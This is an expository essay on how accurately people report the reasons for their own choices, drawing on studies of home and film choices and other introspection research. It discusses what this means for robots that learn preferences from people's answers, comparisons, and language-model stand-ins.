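Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask people how much each feature mattered and compare their answers with weights inferred from their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. The options varied in nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers fitted weights to their choices.

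The researchers also showed each participant's choices to another person, who guessed the weights and earned a bonus for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation with the fitted weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made the choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, excluding people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
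| Observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

These correlations are higher than in most earlier work. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower correlations in studies from the 1970s and 1980s to the assumption that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their own participants did this. If someone decides by size alone and the model assumes a weighted sum, the fitted weights may be wrong, and an accurate report will look like a mistake. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and the average prediction was only 0.44.

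Observers saw all the same choices and could guess at the same plausible reasons, but they did worse. People therefore seem to have some private information about their own choices rather than merely guessing, although that information needn't come from introspection alone.

However, the conditions favoured accurate answers, because the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose and showed them every attribute. Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and no measure the researchers tried, including questionnaires about introspection, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A robot therefore can't easily tell which users to believe. It could compare each user's stated weights with their choices, but if this took 100 choices, there would be little reason to ask for the weights.

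Farber (2026) reports a much worse result in a student thesis on food choice. Only 12.9% of the 471 participants named the top attribute that their choices implied. With nine attributes, random guessing would give about 11%. But each participant made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so some mismatches may come from errors in the inferred weights.

The stocking experiment and the study of homes and films are compatible. Size is an obvious thing to consider when renting a home, but few shoppers would think of an item's position on a table as a reason to prefer it. People's answers about relevance are probably more trustworthy for features they deliberately weighed than for influences they didn't notice.

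### When answers and choices disagree

Suppose a passenger compares pairs of simulated drives and sincerely says that speed doesn't matter, only the distance to other cars. In 20 pairs where the distances are equal, the passenger picks the slower drive 18 times. Someone indifferent to speed would pick the slower drive at least that often only about 0.02% of the time, so the passenger's choices do depend on speed.

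The learner should follow the passenger's choices here, at least until the passenger has seen the pattern, because a slower ride evidently suits them. Peng and colleagues' method in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* would do the opposite by adding a swapped copy of the pair, in which the passenger prefers the faster drive, whenever the passenger explained a choice without mentioning speed.

For the stockings, it makes more sense to follow what people say than to copy what they chose. A shopping robot that always brought the rightmost item would reproduce the shoppers' choices without giving them anything they want.

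People's choices shouldn't always override what they say, even when the feature affects what they end up with, as speed does but position on a table doesn't. Suppose a manager says that an applicant's accent doesn't matter, yet consistently favours applicants with a local accent. The accent is part of the outcome, because the manager will work with the person they hire. A hiring system should still follow the manager's statement, and the manager would probably agree.

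The dispute is about what a preference is. If it's whatever governs a person's choices, the accent is a causal feature and the manager's statement is a mistake. If it's what the person would endorse on reflection, the mistake is in the choices. Neither definition works for every case, so a learner that finds a conflict should show it to the person. For example, it could ask a passenger, "You chose the slower drive in 18 of 20 pairs. Should I keep driving slowly?" The passenger then judges a known pattern instead of guessing whether one exists.

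### Errors that repetition confirms

Random mistakes and fixed misconceptions can produce the same error rate in a single round of questions. Suppose 79% of answers about relevance are correct. This could happen because everyone has a 21% chance of making a mistake each time, or because 79% of people always answer correctly and the rest hold a misconception and always answer wrongly.

If a learner asks each person seven times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 96% of the time in the first population but only 79% in the second. If errors were independent, seven identical answers from one person would justify odds of (0.79/0.21)⁷, or about 10,700 to 1, that the answer is right. In the second population, the true odds are still about 3.8 to 1, so a learner that assumes independence will be far too confident.

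Asking more people doesn't help if they share the misconception. Nearly all the shoppers denied the effect of position, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Learners need other evidence, such as a comparison between two options that differ only in the disputed feature.

Good question design can turn some systematic errors into random ones. If people favour the option on the right and a robot always shows the path it currently ranks highest there, the bias will reinforce that ranking. Showing each path on a random side makes the bias favour both paths equally often. The robot then needs more comparisons, but the bias no longer skews what it learns.

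Simulations rarely test systematic errors. Basu and colleagues varied how randomly their simulated users answered feature questions. As the answers got noisier, the method's performance fell towards that of using comparisons alone. A user who names the same wrong feature every time could push performance below that level, because the errors wouldn't cancel out.

### Explaining a machine's failure

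People can't use introspection to explain a machine's failures, so they have to judge from its behavior, like the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues. Those observers saw 100 choices, whereas a user whose robot has crashed into a table may have seen only one failure. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng and colleagues cite earlier work to assert that people are bad at explaining such failures, but their own five-person pilot is weak evidence for this.

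The better evidence is that people improved when they saw a counterfactual, and that in 9 of 24 tasks, participants who watched a robot's attempt emphasised only the wrong features. But counterfactuals didn't help with the highway crashes in *ACTER*. How well people diagnose a machine therefore seems to depend heavily on what it shows them. A robot could show several successes and failures side by side, which would be closer to what the observers had.

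### What the robot studies could measure

Most of the experiments with robots and reward learning avoided the kinds of error that matter most here.

| Study | Participants | Source of the preferences | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Thomaz | 18 | Everyday knowledge | Whether the answers were right |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | Participants themselves | Whether the named features were the real reasons |
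| *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* | 20 | Researchers | Whether people know what they want |
| *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* | 36 | Researchers | Whether people know what drives their choices |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | 12 | Researchers | Explanations that name the wrong feature |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | 12 | Researchers | The same |
| Hwang and colleagues, ReCouPLe | None | A program | Any human error |

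When researchers assign preferences to participants, they know the correct answers, but the participants don't need self-knowledge to give them. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by inferring each person's weights from a long series of choices. Robotics researchers could do the same with a few participants before testing shorter methods on them.

Small samples can also miss a misconception. If one person in ten holds it, there is about a 28% chance (0.9¹²) that a group of 12 includes nobody who does. A study that misses these people may show that a method helps on average, but it can't show how badly the method fails for them.

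### Edited scenes and leading questions

A question about an edited scene adds another source of error, because the person may respond to the editing. Suppose an image editor adds a pedestrian to a sunny road but leaves out the shadow. One driver may say "brake", while another thinks the figure is a picture on a billboard and says "keep going". The learner would then record a disagreement about pedestrians when the drivers disagreed only about what the image showed. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, people saw edited simulations, where a changed colour looks as natural as the original, so people may not be as accurate with edited photographs. Current video editors can also alter the rest of a scene when asked to change one object, as Kim and colleagues found with *ReShoot* in 2026. A learner could reduce this risk by first asking what the person sees.

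The wording of a question can suggest an answer too. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Almost nobody mentioned the word pairs as a reason. When asked about the pairs directly, about a third said they had probably been influenced, but these reports were not accurate. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, up to 2.4 times as many students reported one as were estimated to have been influenced.

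The explanations in *Asking Smarter Questions* direct people's attention to the neglected features, as intended, but they also imply that those features matter. The effect can be unpredictable. In the earlier study by Merker and colleagues, participants reacted to the same explanation in opposite ways. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could word its questions to reveal the answer it expects, such as by ending them with "right?". This would make the robot's beliefs clearer but might also encourage people to agree. A more neutral question would be "Does the distance to the laptop matter, or can I ignore it?"

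### A language model in place of the person

A language model doesn't get fatigued by repeated questions, and both methods by Merker and colleagues use one to decide which features are irrelevant before the robot asks the person anything. The model works from a description of the task, so it is in much the same position as the students who predicted the effect of a passage they hadn't read.

The 2025 results of Morris and colleagues suggest that substituting a language model's answers for a person's can lose a lot of information. The loss should be small if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people's reports rest on common theories about causes, because the model probably knows the same theories. But people's own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes as observers' guesses did, and five times as much for films. Observers who were demographically similar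 to the person they judged did no better than others, so giving a language model a user's age and background may not help much either, although the study tested only human observers.

This matters more when people's preferences differ. Almost everyone wants a robot to keep a knife away from a child, so a language model can safely answer for them, but it can't know what one parent wants done with a half-built Lego model. The 2025 experiments on Masked IRL don't measure how well a language model can answer for people whose preferences differ, because the researchers assigned the preferences and the language model only had to interpret instructions.

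Language models also make systematic errors, and repeated errors are easy to mistake for independent agreement. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes all ten judgements of each feature from one model. The judgements probably share that model's misconceptions, yet the method becomes more confident as more of them agree.
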